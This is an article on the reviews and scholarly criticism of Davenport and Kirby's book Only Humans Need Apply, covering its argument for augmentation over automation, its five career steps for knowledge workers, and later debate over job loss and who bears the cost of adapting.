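# Reception and criticism of Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby's Only Humans Need Apply

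## What the book argued

*Only Humans Need Apply: Winners and Losers in the Age of Smart Machines* is a business book about how office workers and professionals can keep their jobs as computers learn to make decisions. HarperBusiness published it in May 2016. Thomas Davenport is a professor of management and information technology at Babson College. Julia Kirby was an editor at Harvard Business Review and later at Harvard University Press. They wrote for knowledge workers, such as lawyers, analysts, teachers and editors, who earn their living mainly by handling information and making judgements. They argued that automation, in which a machine takes over a task that a person used to do, would reach part of almost every such job. Their answer was augmentation, in which people and machines work together on a task to make the person's work more valuable. The business and trade press reviewed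 the book widely.

Much of the debate Davenport and Kirby joined was pessimistic. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, had estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, and journalists quoted the number constantly. In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), Martin Ford argued that more education would not rescue workers this time, because there would be fewer jobs. Jerry Kaplan's *Humans Need Not Apply*, from the same year, raised the prospect of billions of destitute people, according to a Common Dreams (2015) article on the two books. Davenport and Kirby's title reverses Kaplan's, according to *Human factors in the automation debate*, a review in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, traces the title instead to a popular video by the YouTube creator CGP Grey, also called *Humans Need Not Apply*. In an O'Reilly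 interview, *Tom Davenport on mitigating AI’s impact on jobs and business*, Davenport put himself "kind of in the middle", between the optimists and the people who quoted the 47%.

The book grew out of "Beyond Automation", an article Davenport and Kirby published in Harvard Business Review in June 2015. They proposed asking what new things people could achieve with better thinking machines to help them, instead of the usual question of which human tasks machines will soon do faster and more cheaply. Electronic Design's *Consider robots your team members in a relay race* highlighted this change of question. A columnist in Canadian Lawyer welcomed the article's "shiny optimism" after several robot-apocalypse books that the columnist found useful but "rather wearying".

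### Three eras, and one rule

Davenport and Kirby divide the history of automation into three eras by the kind of work machines took over. In the first, engines and mechanical equipment replaced exhausting physical labour. In the second, during the twentieth century, computers took over routine clerical and service work, such as that of airline reservations clerks. In the third, now beginning, machines automate decisions. Davenport and Kirby describe this era's potential victims as "people like the writers and readers of this book", a line quoted in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Learning to Work with Our Increasingly Smart Machines* (2016).

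Davenport and Kirby argue that "If work can be codified, it can be automated", a passage the bookseller Porchlight highlighted in its piece *Only Humans Need Apply* (2016). To codify work is to set it down as rules or procedures that a machine can follow. They add that if a machine can do the work economically, sooner or later it will. This matters for the advice that follows, since it means some work is safe only because nobody would profit from automating it.

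The rule applies to tasks, and a job is made up of many tasks. In *Joint Effort*, an extract from the first chapter, Davenport and Kirby argue that if a machine can do 10% of a certain job, the job survives, but nine people can now do what used to take ten. Workers are "nudged, nudged, nudged toward the door", and a computer rarely replaces any one of them outright. The nine who stay are usually glad of the change. Few lawyers objected when software began to take over discovery, the tedious search through documents and transcripts for evidence in a lawsuit.

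Davenport and Kirby's alternative is augmentation. Morris's review, also titled *Only Humans Need Apply*, quotes their account of it, in which an employer starts from what people and machines each do today and looks for a collaboration that deepens the work. They write, "The intent is never to have less work for those expensive, high-maintenance humans." Davenport's stock example was freestyle chess, in which players may use any mix of people and computers. MassTLC's account of one of his talks describes a 2005 tournament where two amateurs with three laptops beat both grandmasters and supercomputers.

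That definition depends on what the employer intends. The same software that frees nine lawyers from dull work makes the tenth unnecessary, and the firm decides whether to find the tenth more valuable work.

### The five steps

Five of the book's ten chapters set out options for the individual worker. In a Brisbane lecture also titled *Only Humans Need Apply*, Davenport (2016) applied all five to insurance underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer should accept and on what terms.

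| Step | What the worker does | An underwriter who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Step up | Makes the broad, unstructured decisions that sit above the automated system | Manages the whole portfolio of risks and watches for signs that the rules need changing |
| Step aside | Moves to work that computers do badly, such as selling or motivating people | Concentrates on agents and customers |
| Step in | Monitors, corrects and improves the computer's decisions | Becomes expert in the underwriting software and modifies it |
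| Step narrowly | Finds a specialty too small to be worth automating | Insures, say, only dry cleaners |
| Step forward | Builds the next generation of systems | Develops underwriting systems for an insurer or a software vendor |

Davenport and Kirby call stepping in the option "at the heart of what we call augmentation", a phrase Gonsowski quotes in *A Clear View or a Short Distance?*. Their model for it is Ralph Losey, an American lawyer who specialized in predictive coding, in which software learns from a lawyer's decisions which documents in a large collection are relevant to a case. In an interview with Gonsowski in *A Changing World*, Losey described the work as a "hybrid" method with the human in control. He did not think the role was new, because people in the 1980s called it being a power user, and he had been one since he put a personal computer on his desk in 1981. He also thought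 it suited only people who enjoy tinkering with software, and he recommended the other steps to everyone else.

To illustrate stepping forward, Davenport and Kirby profile Zahir Balaporia, who introduced automated decision systems at the trucking company Schneider National. *‘Steps’ to analytics success* (2016), a review in the magazine of the professional analytics society INFORMS, notes that the chapter also covers product managers, marketers and consultants, so the step is open to more than programmers. People who step up decide which work goes to people, which goes to machines and how the two fit together. The reviewer calls these big jobs, "few in number". In a podcast summarised by Vault, Davenport gave the example of a hedge fund manager who leaves the trades to algorithms but changes, retires or adds algorithms according to how the portfolio is doing.

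Stepping aside covers therapists, artisans, entertainers and people who explain computers' decisions to customers. Business Standard's reviewer cites Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. A computer rated him too risky for a mortgage refinancing in 2014, and someone had to explain why. The reviewer illustrates stepping narrowly with a 1997 Errol Morris film about a topiary gardener, a lion tamer, an expert on naked mole rats and a robot inventor. Davenport's example in the press was a lawyer who handles cases about malfunctioning garage door openers.

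Several of the steps are temporary. Davenport's lecture slides define stepping aside as work that people do better than computers, "at least for now". Just before the book's publication, HackerNoon suggested to him that machines might one day be better than people at everything. He replied that it would be foolish to discount the possibility, but that it would not happen soon: "The singularity is not near!"

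### The advice to employers

The third chapter is titled "Don't automate, augment". In the ninth, Davenport and Kirby apply this idea to managers and call augmentation "the only viable enterprise strategy". Their argument is about competition and has little to do with kindness to staff.

The argument is roughly that automating a process cuts a firm's costs, but rivals can soon copy any advantage that comes from software. Once everyone in the industry has automated, prices and margins fall, which Davenport described to O'Reilly as "a kind of a downward spiral". Meanwhile, the firm has fixed its process in code and finds it harder to innovate. *Cognitive computing*, a review in KMWorld, makes this point most strongly, saying that complete automation defeats itself because it locks a company into a solution that will soon be obsolete. Rivals cannot so easily copy the work of capable people with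 good machines. Firms therefore compete on "the distinctiveness that augmentation" allows, and they have to attract and keep such people.

The book's argument seems sound as a case against automating everything, but it is weaker as a promise about employment. A firm can be distinctive with a small number of excellent people, and the argument doesn't show how many it will keep.

Davenport's practical advice to organisations was to plan for augmentation from the start, choose technology that fits the problem, get good at designing jobs for people and machines together, put someone in charge of augmentation, and give staff the options and time to move. In Fortune's *The 7 Skills You’ll Need to Manage Smart Machines at Work* (2016), he predicted that managers would divide the work, with people of high emotional intelligence leading "the remaining humans" and AI experts managing the machines.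 Managers would also need to know when to distrust a system. Companies, he said, had learned from the 2008 crash how fast a bad algorithm can lose money.

### Eight lawyers instead of ten

Davenport and Kirby did expect job losses. They warned that workers may really be racing against other people, and that those who keep getting smarter will probably take "one of the diminished number of jobs left". In his 2016 talks, Davenport said some knowledge workers would lose their jobs, but slowly and "on the margins". His rough estimate was, "We'll need 8 lawyers instead of 10."

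The size of that loss depends on demand for legal work. If eight lawyers can do the work of ten, each produces 1.25 times as much as before. If demand stays the same, two in ten jobs disappear, a 20% cut, which is a good deal more than the word "margins" suggests. If demand grows by a fraction *g*, the number of lawyers needed is 8 × (1 + *g*). Growth of 25% brings that number back to ten, while growth of 10% leaves 8.8 lawyers, a cut of 12%.

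The argument therefore depends on how slowly the software spreads. Demand growing at 2% a year takes about eleven years to rise by a quarter. If the software takes that long to spread, the profession need not shrink. But if it spreads in five years, demand will have risen only about 10%, and roughly one job in eight will be gone.

Davenport cited bank tellers as evidence that automation eliminates jobs slowly. The United States had about 500,000 tellers in both 1980 and 2016, despite cash machines and online banking. He conceded that this meant fewer tellers per person. The population grew from about 227 million to 323 million over the period, so the number per person fell by some 30%. This fits the arithmetic above, because machines did reduce the need for tellers but population growth hid the reduction.

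In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Vault, Davenport said job loss from automation would not be "catastrophic" but was "a nasty experience". He added that people who lose their jobs this way tend to lose them "for the rest of their lives". On timing, Davenport and Kirby's maxim was "never mistake a clear view for short distance", although they expected significant change within a decade.

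### What governments should do

Davenport and Kirby saw little need for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not, because they expected most people to go on finding paid work. Their case takes up a short section of the last chapter, which they adapted for Fortune magazine. Davenport and Kirby (2016), in *What Governments Can Do When Robots Take Our Jobs*, did not object to the cost, since they accepted that productivity gains would let a rich society pay for either guaranteed incomes or guaranteed jobs. They also did not claim to know that free money makes people lazy, and they applauded the Dutch city of Utrecht for testing this on people already receiving welfare. One group would get its payments with no conditions, another would follow a new set of rules, and a control group would stay under existing law, which required them to look for work.

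Davenport and Kirby objected to basic income, arguing that work is worth having for itself. They cited surveys in which people around the world ranked a good job above almost everything else, and studies which found that paying the unemployed does not make them as happy as putting them back to work. People without jobs, they added, mostly sleep more, watch more television and browse the internet rather than take up pursuits such as painting. On the a16z podcast, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, they argued that linking basic income to automation was "depressing and even damaging".

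Davenport and Kirby conclude, "Guaranteed jobs, in our book, still beat guaranteed incomes hands down". They suggest that governments could pay artists, as the United States did in the 1930s, or pay for community work that volunteers now do. The jobs must teach something, they argue. They describe a street sweeper with a straw broom outside a new Chinese skyscraper, who learns nothing from work a machine could do better. They contrast this with Finland's response to the collapse of Nokia's phone business. The government offered grants and training to laid-off engineers who wanted to start companies, and pressed Nokia to do more for them, including letting them use unwanted patents almost for free. Davenport and Kirby also leave room for tax changes, in case automation sends most of the gains to a few winners, but they do not say which changes.

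Davenport was less sure about workers outside the book's audience. He told O'Reilly that long-distance truck drivers, about three million people by his count, would need more help than knowledge workers, who are used to retraining. He said "maybe" some guaranteed income would be necessary for the drivers, though he would still prefer guaranteed jobs.

The book closes with an appeal to readers to build better relationships with machines, "individually and collectively". Its chapters focus mostly on the individual. Five give workers advice on how to adapt, one addresses managers, and one covers everything society might do.

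## Reviews in 2016 and 2017: praise for practical advice, and doubts

Reviewers found Davenport and Kirby's five steps for workers useful and their examples convincing, and several urged people to read the book. But they worried that employers might prefer cheaper machines, and that governments and schools might not act in time.

Many of these reviewers belonged to the book's intended audience. Jim McGee and Harold Jarche blogged about knowledge work, and KMWorld is a trade magazine for people who manage companies' information. Vijay Mehrotra, a business professor at the University of San Francisco, wrote the column in INFORMS's magazine and told its readers that most of them were already stepping forward. They were better placed than most people to take the book's advice, so their approval is weak evidence that the advice would suit someone like a paralegal.

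The Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal and Forbes, where Gil Press wrote about it in 2016, covered the book. Ten years later, however, Davenport wrote in *Decades of Fearing Automation but Hoping for Augmentation* that it "didn't sell terribly well", and guessed that people prefer scary books to reassuring ones. In its description, which the bookshop Green Bean Books reproduces, the publisher promises a "positive look at the rise of automation" but also warns that nearly half of working Americans could lose their jobs to technology. This is close to the 47% estimate from which Davenport was distancing himself in interviews.

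### Advice that readers could use

Davenport and Kirby wanted readers to feel "a sense of agency", meaning that they could still decide how to respond to automation. McGee, in *Review – Only Humans Need Apply* (2017), thought they had largely succeeded. He credited the case histories, which follow employers as they redivide particular jobs, task by task, between people and machines, and thought this more interesting than the usual articles about robots taking everyone's jobs. He found the names of the steps "a little cute", but thought the steps covered the range of possibilities. He also wanted more on Doug Engelbart, the computer pioneer who set out a programme for augmenting human intellect in 1962, but accepted that Davenport and Kirby knew their audience.

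In a 2016 Financial Times review, Andrew Hill picked out a redundant lawyer who became an expert at overseeing automated contract reviews, and an editor who developed a computer system for publishing sports statistics and earnings reports. Cases like these show that a step is possible, but not how often people who try it succeed, since an author looking for augmented workers will mostly find people who still have jobs.

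The book opens with the legend of John Henry, the railway worker who beat a steam drill and died of the effort. Business Standard's reviewer took the story to mean that competing with machines is hopeless, and presented the book's argument as an exercise in which readers break their jobs into tasks, separate those that can be codified from those that can't yet, and get better at the second group. The reviewer preferred this "specific, practical advice" to the "scarily sensational" books on the same subject.

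KMWorld's reviewer thought the book was "much more than a self-help guide" because it also covers technology trends and the companies behind them. The reviewer found the case for augmentation convincing, reasoning that computers can handle huge amounts of information consistently, while people can spot bottlenecks, make moral judgements and draw on experience of the real world. This reasoning holds as long as that division of abilities stays the same, but Davenport and Kirby expected machines to keep taking over tasks from people. A worker who follows the exercise in Business Standard will therefore have to repeat it.

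### Would employers choose augmentation?

Hill's review of 11 May 2016 placed the book in the "sub-genre of techno-optimism", at the opposite end of the bookshelf from Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*. He began with a story about Garry Kasparov's 1997 chess match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. According to an IBM executive, a software bug caused Deep Blue to play a random move. Kasparov assumed the machine was smarter than it was, and later made a strategic error that helped it win. Hill used the story to illustrate Davenport and Kirby's warning that people could give up too easily.

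He thought Davenport and Kirby had outlined the gloomier forecasts "deftly", and he accepted that pairing adaptable people with computers can remove tedious work and make the change humane. But he doubted that firms would do it. "Simply asserting this bright future will not make it occur", he wrote, arguing that bosses are strongly tempted to choose the most efficient robot.

Davenport and Kirby relied partly on public opinion here. They expected that efforts to keep workers employable would become part of a company's "social licence to operate", the public acceptance a business needs in addition to legal permission. Hill asked whether this was wishful thinking and, even if it wasn't, whether it would happen soon enough.

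Both questions seem fair. The idea of a social licence comes from mining, where an angry community can block a road or hold up a permit. Office workers have no similar power over a firm that quietly decides not to refill a post, and the public rarely hears about it. The appeal to social licence also fits awkwardly with the book's main argument to employers, that augmentation gives firms a competitive advantage. If it reliably did, firms would keep people for profit and need much less outside pressure.

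Mehrotra found evidence for the same worry inside the book. Near the end, Davenport recalls an insurance executive who wanted to automate claims processing to cut labour costs and please Wall Street. Mehrotra thought this attitude typical of executives. He quoted Davenport and Kirby's claim that firms will compete on distinctiveness and replied, "I am more ambivalent". He cited slow job growth since the Great Recession and middle-class wages that had stagnated for much longer. He published a revised version that November in *Book Reviews* (2016), a regular column in the journal Interfaces. Drexel University's catalogue credits it to Wenjing Shen, who edits the column, but Mehrotra signed it.

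Davenport and Kirby say that rivals soon copy any saving that comes from software. The example of the insurance executive does not refute this, but it helps explain why a manager might automate anyway. Shareholders can reward a lower wage bill this quarter, while any loss of distinctiveness may come years later, under a different chief executive.

Mehrotra's remedy is a bit odd after this diagnosis, because it gives the insurance executive no reason to behave differently. He was struck by how much creativity, judgement and entrepreneurial skill individuals would need, and he worried about how to teach his students and his 12-year-old daughter to avoid getting "Stepped On or Stepped Over". He suggested that they also read a career guide, *The Startup of You*, and concluded that people would have to see themselves as "technology-enabled creative ventures" instead of employees, which may be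 sensible advice for his daughter.

### The 2026 test and the book jacket

Hill ended by calling the book "a fine call to action in the face of uncertainty" and proposing that someone program an automated story-writing tool to produce a sequel in 2026. He wrote that we would know only then whether the people who stepped up, in or forward had kept a fulfilling working life or "were merely treading water ahead of a tsunami".

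This is a good test but hard to run. People who retrain early are probably more ambitious than colleagues who don't, and might have done well anyway, so a fair version would compare them with similar people who didn't retrain. A tsunami that has not arrived by 2026 could still arrive in 2030, so ten good years would not settle the question. Hill also asked only about people who already had a job.

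The publisher's list of praise quotes Hill's compliment but omits what follows, which begins with "But". It also quotes the Wall Street Journal's reviewer, who thought the world in the book "may be unsettling" but is one that "we would all recognize and will likely live to see". That sentence is praise for the book's forecast and leaves open whether its five steps would help anyone.

The list also includes three endorsements, which are not reviews because publishers solicit them to sell books. Erik Brynjolfsson, the MIT economist who co-wrote *The Second Machine Age*, called it the "essential guide to this management revolution". John Hagel, chairman of Deloitte's Center for the Edge, found its case "convincing and inspiring". Manoj Saxena, a former general manager of IBM Watson, said Davenport and Kirby were "correct" and that the sooner readers learned about augmentation, the more successful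 they would be in the labour market.

All three had some connection to Davenport or to the subject. Brynjolfsson was a founder of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where Davenport was a fellow. Davenport was a senior adviser to Deloitte's analytics business, and Saxena had run a business that sold smart machines. These connections don't make them insincere. Brynjolfsson, at least, was not simply optimistic about workers, since Mehrotra cited one of his talks as the source for gloomy remarks on jobs and wages.

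### The first rungs of the ladder

Jarche, a Canadian consultant on workplace learning, quotes Davenport and Kirby's admission that employers have apparently "automated away the first few rungs" of the usual career ladder. This matters for the book's advice because beginners used to learn the "soft skills" they needed to deal with customers and get things done in a large organisation while doing routine work, and automating that work also removed the training. Mehrotra likewise noted that firms had already automated many entry-level jobs or sent them abroad. Even Porchlight, a bookseller that sold the book, wrote that technology was "effectively replacing the need for new workers".

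Davenport and Kirby advise students who want step-in jobs to learn as much as they can at school and from on-the-job training in internships. This advice seems thin, because stepping in means catching the computer's mistakes, and people have mostly learned to do that by first doing the work themselves. Jarche's example is a senior litigator who gave up commercial litigation to concentrate on software-aided discovery. A firm that stops giving juniors documents to review can staff that role for now with people like him, but it will have trouble replacing them when they retire. Internships would help if there were enough of them, although interns, too, learn from routine tasks.

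In *AI and the Entry-Level Problem*, Davenport recalls that he had already raised this concern in an earlier article with Jeanne Harris, in which they said it was unclear where companies would find "tomorrow's experts" as the lower ranks thinned out. He was still "much more optimistic" when he wrote *Only Humans Need Apply* than he became once generative AI arrived.

Jarche's "chilling example" of automation was Facebook. Jay Parikh, its vice-president of engineering, said the company needed only one data-centre technician for every 25,000 servers, when most IT departments had one for every 200 or 500. For 100,000 servers, that means four technicians instead of somewhere between 200 and 500, a far larger reduction than Davenport's estimate of eight lawyers instead of ten. Automation probably explains only part of the difference, because Facebook, unlike an ordinary IT department, ran enormous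 numbers of similar machines. The figures also don't show that any technician lost a job, though they suggest how few openings a fast-growing company may create.

Jarche also quoted a passage about a 2014 report from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which counted 45 million people out of work and blamed a structural change partly due to automation. This evidence is weaker now, because unemployment across the OECD fell for most of the next five years. The point about career ladders still holds, because a country can have low unemployment but few places for trainee lawyers.

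### Who would create the jobs?

Jarche doubted that schools were preparing students for automated workplaces. Business Standard's reviewer, an adviser at the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, complained that governments concentrate on science, technology and quantitative skills, which suit people who step in, up or forward. The reviewer expected half of all workers to step aside or step narrowly, and thought education policy did little for them. The reviewer also wanted international regulation of AI and incentives for companies to create "humans-only" work, but conceded that "we have rarely made wise public choices".

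This reviewer remained concerned about managing the transition, particularly in poor countries like India, where the book has less to offer. By the reviewer's figures, knowledge workers make up 25% to 50% of the workforce in advanced economies, and the share in India is far lower, so advice for lawyers and analysts does not apply to most Indian workers.

The reviewer thought Davenport and Kirby were right to reject income transfers, but for different reasons. The reviewer objected to the cost and to the effect on people's willingness to work, and Davenport and Kirby had relied on neither point. The reviewer's example of a bad transfer was India's rural employment guarantee, which at the time promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Davenport and Kirby wanted guaranteed jobs of this kind instead of a guaranteed income, although they would have asked what the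 workers were learning.

Bob Morris, who reread the book and called it a "must read", also disagreed with this part of it. He thought it "naive to think that government will create jobs" for people without employable skills, and wrote that they must prepare themselves to work alongside machines and then look for such work. Davenport and Kirby had proposed roughly what Morris considered naive, but he did not mention that he disagreed with them.

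## Objections from scholars and economists: job loss and who must adapt

The fullest academic criticism of the book is *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, a review essay by the management scholars Raisch and Krakowski (2021). They discussed the book together with *The Second Machine Age*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and *Human + Machine*, by Paul Daugherty and James Wilson of the consultancy Accenture. They thought the three books gave managers the same account of AI, in which a firm chooses between automation and augmentation and does better with augmentation. They objected that this choice doesn't always last, because augmentation can lead to automation.

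Raisch and Krakowski found the books' arguments "difficult to refute" when applied to a single task at a single moment. A firm can write down the rules for processing expense claims and hand the work to a machine. Nobody fully knows the rules for judging job applicants, so a firm keeps its experts on that task and gives them a machine to work with. Raisch and Krakowski asked what happens to the experts' task, and to the work around it, after a few years.

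### How experts teach the machine

Experts who work with a machine-learning system also train it. They supply past cases with known results, and the system looks for patterns that connect the two. The experts discard coincidental patterns, add others from experience and run the system again. After enough rounds, the system may be able to do the task without them.

At JP Morgan Chase, the American bank, experienced human resources managers spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of how well a candidate would perform, and to remove predictors that were statistically biased or socially unacceptable. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates, hoping to make it fairer, more consistent, faster and more efficient.

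Symrise, a fragrance company, spent two years developing an AI system. The system searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between types of customer and combinations of ingredients. The company's master perfumers confirmed some of these links, rejected others and added their own. Symrise then considered the system robust enough to generate ideas by itself. It now takes a customer's requirements and searches for new formulas much faster and more widely than a perfumer could.

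This result follows from Davenport and Kirby's own rule that machines can automate whatever people can codify. The workers they describe as stepping in, who monitor and correct a system, often do the codifying. Ralph Losey's predictive coding worked in much the same way. Davenport and Kirby expected machines to keep improving, but they made stepping in central to their advice on staying employed. At Symrise and JP Morgan Chase, however, experts lost part of their work to the machine by stepping in.

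Raisch and Krakowski say only that this happens "sometimes", and their two cases, both taken from press reports, can't show how often. They don't report that either company cut jobs.

They also expected some automated tasks to return to people. JP Morgan Chase's model was trained on records of the bank's past employees. If bankers come to need advanced data science skills, those records will be a poor guide, and the bank will need its human resources managers to rework the model, which will help those managers only if they still work there.

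### The tasks on either side

Automating one task at Symrise changed the tasks before and after it. Perfumers now begin by entering the customer's aims and constraints into the system, which proposes formulas. They often revise those aims and constraints when they see the results, then choose a formula by smell, expertise and intuition. Afterwards, they use the system to try different doses of the ingredients, sometimes through hundreds of rounds.

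This part of the argument gives more reason for hope about jobs. Symrise will need as many perfumers as before if refining formulas takes up the time they used to spend inventing them, or if faster work brings in enough new customers. Raisch and Krakowski give no figures on either point, so their example doesn't settle whether augmentation eliminates jobs.

The critics expected people to remain part of such processes, because somebody had to set the goals and take responsibility for the results, and because machines could not smell a perfume, judge whether a candidate would fit in or persuade a colleague. They thought full automation of complex managerial work was impossible "in the foreseeable future". They therefore shared one of the book's most important assumptions.

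One of their reasons was that a machine can do only the specific task its makers trained it for. This is out of date, since a single language model can now draft a contract, write code and summarise a job application. The change makes their point about experts teaching machines more worrying, because a machine that can also do related tasks leaves the experts less work to move to.

### "Technology utopians"

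Raisch and Krakowski called Davenport and Kirby, along with Daugherty and Wilson, "technology utopians" for arguing that people would stay in control and use augmentation to produce huge benefits for business and society. In a footnote, they exempted Brynjolfsson and McAfee, whose discussion they considered far more balanced. They placed Martin Ford among the "doomsayers" and thought both camps equally biased.

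The charge best fits the book's advice to employers. Davenport and Kirby predicted that a company which had emphasised augmentation all along would "win big". Raisch and Krakowski replied that augmentation is expensive and often fails, that people bring their biases to it, and that a firm that has invested heavily may respond to failure by investing more. They wanted firms to combine augmentation with automation and keep a person responsible for the whole process. They warned that a firm that automates everything loses the people who know how to change its processes.

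"Utopian" seems an unfair description of the whole book. Davenport and Kirby warned that there would be fewer jobs, and Davenport expected eight lawyers to do the work of ten. Raisch and Krakowski also cite the book to support part of their own case. They draw from it the point that owners may prefer automation because it is efficient, while managers who could lose their jobs prefer augmentation, and the warning that firms which automate to cut costs are racing toward "the zero-margin reality of commoditized work". Davenport and Kirby knew about these pressures but, unlike their critics, thought a well-advised firm could put augmentation first and keep it there.

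Raisch and Krakowski's warning of a new "digital divide" is a more serious objection for a book addressed to professionals. They expect that if firms pursue only augmentation, tension will arise between the few people with the skills and resources for it and everyone else. The book's advice could work for its readers and still widen that divide.

Their answer was that firms should automate some tasks and use the time saved to train people for harder ones. UBS's investment bank automated clients' requests for fund transfers, which had each taken a banker 45 minutes, and the bankers used the time to work on trading strategies with another AI tool. Unilever automated its first assessment of job candidates and left the final selection to people working with machines. This reportedly saved 70,000 person-days of interviewing and assessment, and £1 million a year. Those figures imply a saving of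 only about £14 per day of work, so "days" may be a slip for "hours". Raisch and Krakowski also don't say what happened to Unilever's recruiters, so the example is weak evidence that combining the two approaches protects jobs.

### Does augmentation prevent job loss?

In *The Future Is Rosie?* (2025), the roboticist Laurel Riek and the technology and labour scholar Lilly Irani, both at the University of California, San Diego, go further than Raisch and Krakowski. They list five "myths" they often hear from technologists, including that augmenting work instead of automating it will prevent displacement. They dispute the general claim and don't present their argument as criticism of Davenport and Kirby.

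Their main evidence is two cases from Raisch and Krakowski, which they slightly overstate. They say that workers at both companies had "unwittingly automated key elements of their jobs" after a year. At Symrise it took two years, and Raisch and Krakowski don't say that workers at either company were unaware of what they were doing. Their awareness matters because workers who know they are training a replacement can try to bargain over it.

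They also describe robots meant to help skilled workers that ended up unused. A Japanese nursing home bought a robot called Hug to lift patients, which might have saved its staff from serious back injuries. Within days it was in a closet. Residents found it uncomfortable, and the staff felt it took away the most important part of their job, caring for people with their own hands. This shows augmentation failing, but it doesn't support the claim about displacement, because nobody lost a job to the robot.

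Davenport had already taken the opposite view. He and Steven Miller, a professor at Singapore Management University, studied 29 cases of people working with AI for their book *Working with AI*. In a webinar that MIT Sloan reported on, Davenport said they had concluded that augmentation did not seem to cost people their jobs. Miller said there that automation means a machine does enough of a person's tasks to effectively displace them. Under that definition, a case that ends in displacement counts as automation rather than augmentation, which makes the conclusion easier to reach.

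The timing of such studies also matters. A researcher who visited Symrise during the first two years would have found perfumers working closely with a machine and no sign that it would soon generate ideas alone. Davenport and Miller's cases are good evidence that augmented work exists and that people can do well in it. To find out whether it lasts, researchers would have to return to the same workplaces several years later and count the jobs, including those the employer never refilled.

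### Who should bear the cost of adapting?

Even if enough jobs remain, somebody has to pay for retraining and bear the risk that it fails. In *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism?* (2019), Jamie Morgan of Leeds Beckett University argues that the literature on the "fourth industrial revolution" leaves both mostly to workers. He was criticising consultancies, the World Economic Forum and Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate, not Davenport and Kirby.

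Morgan thinks forecasts of job loss do some of the harm themselves. He worries that they create a feeling that "the future is coming, so you better get used to it", and that governments then feel less need to prepare. He sums up the British government's approach as "you do it, we know you can". He also sees no reason to trust either of two prominent estimates, because both leave out the laws, institutions and decisions that will shape the result. Frey and Osborne asked experts whether technology could do the main tasks of 70 occupations, yes or no, and then used an algorithm to extend the answers to 702. They didn't count new kinds of jobs or ask whether employers would choose to replace anyone. An OECD study that treated jobs as bundles of tasks, as Davenport and Kirby did, put only 9% of American employment at high risk.

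Some of this applies to *Only Humans Need Apply*. Most of its advice is for individuals, although Davenport and Kirby also proposed guaranteed jobs and ended with an appeal to act collectively. But Morgan's complaint about governments is also a reason to value the book's advice. A paralegal whose firm has just bought document-review software can't wait for a national debate, and learning the software may help whether or not that debate happens. The sense of agency that reviewers such as McGee valued is worth more to people who can expect little help.

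The advice works less well for a whole profession than for one person, because such advice affects who keeps a job more than how many jobs there are. If all ten lawyers at a firm follow it and the firm needs only eight, two still lose their jobs, though their training may help them elsewhere.

Employers could pay more of the cost of retraining, but many seem reluctant. Riek and Irani cite a McKinsey survey of more than 300 executives, most of whom considered retraining extremely important, though very few had invested in it. Workers whose employers won't pay need money and free time to retrain, and people in badly paid jobs tend to have the least of both.

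In *Automation Anxiety and Augmentation Aspiration* (2022), Elisabeth Kelan of Essex Business School examines whom popular authors imagine when they write about adapting. She studied ten books from 2017 to 2020, all by men. Davenport and Kirby's book came out too early for the sample and, unlike those ten, has a female co-author. Kelan found that the anxiety in the books is mostly about men, both working-class men who cannot reinvent themselves and middle-class men who can no longer support a family. The books discuss law more than any other profession. They also describe social and emotional skills as safe from machines, but rarely consider how gender, class and race affect who gets credit for those skills.

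Her question is also useful for assessing stepping aside, which also relies on skills that computers lack. Care work is hard to automate and often badly paid. Riek and Irani cite sociologists who found that American occupations with more women pay less, even after allowing for education and skill. A lawyer who steps aside into nursing or childcare may therefore avoid automation but take a large pay cut.

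Workers may also keep their jobs but find that machines have made those jobs worse. Kate Crawford, a researcher who studies AI's social effects, makes this point in a reply to the economist Daron Acemoglu in Boston Review. She visited an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where robots carry trays of goods to people, who pick and pack the items. Many workers wore knee supports or wrist guards, and some skipped meals and bathroom breaks to keep up with the required rate. Davenport and Kirby could reasonably say that this isn't augmentation, because they meant work that becomes more valuable. Crawford would ask who decides, since workers usually have to accept the terms their employer offers.

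In a case that Riek and Irani take from the journalist Simon Head, machinists at the Treuhand workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, received specifications from managers and decided for themselves how to make each part on advanced machine tools. Strong unions protected this arrangement. At Caterpillar and John Deere in the United States, engineers specified the process in detail and machinists carried it out, and Head thought the quality suffered. The Chemnitz machinists needed their craft training as well as their unions, so the case is evidence that individual skill and collective power both matter. A few people with rare skills can bargain alone, but most need the support of colleagues, a union or the law.

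### What economists said about employers

Labour economists barely engaged with the book. None appears to have reviewed it, though Brynjolfsson endorsed it on the jacket. Economists did review similar books. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published a labour economist's review of *The Work of the Future*, by the MIT labour economist David Autor, David Mindell and Elisabeth Reynolds. The reviewer found the book reassuring and noted that it called for job security and changes to institutions. *Book Review of Darrell M. West's The Future of Work*, published by the Washington think tank CEPR, is harsher. It accuses West of writing as if politics did not exist, and points out that companies use the prospect of new technology to push wages down.

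Davenport engaged with economists' work more than they engaged with his. In *AI and the Future of Work*, published in The Gradient, he and Miller compared their case studies with three conclusions from the MIT task force's *The Work of the Future*. They agreed with two and found some differences on the third.

Acemoglu, Autor and Brynjolfsson have all written about whether employers have good reason to choose augmentation, the question Andrew Hill raised in his review. Acemoglu, also at MIT, worries about what he calls "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without making a firm much more productive. Suppose a task costs $20 when a person does it and $19 when a machine does. The firm will buy the machine and the worker will lose the task, but a 5% saving is too small to lower prices much or create many jobs elsewhere. In 2019, the Boston Fed's *Augmentation*, an audio report featuring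 Acemoglu, described early signs that firms were treating AI, a brilliant technology, as a so-so one.

Brynjolfsson (2022) agrees with Davenport and Kirby that augmentation creates far more value than machines that merely imitate people, but he thinks there are "excess incentives for automation". One reason is that workers can insist on a share of what they help to produce while a firm still needs them, but lose that power when machines can replace them. In a made-up example, augmentation might create $100 of value and leave the owner with $50 after the workers' share, while automation creates $70 and the owner keeps all of it. The owner would make $20 more by automating, even though the total value created would be $30 lower.

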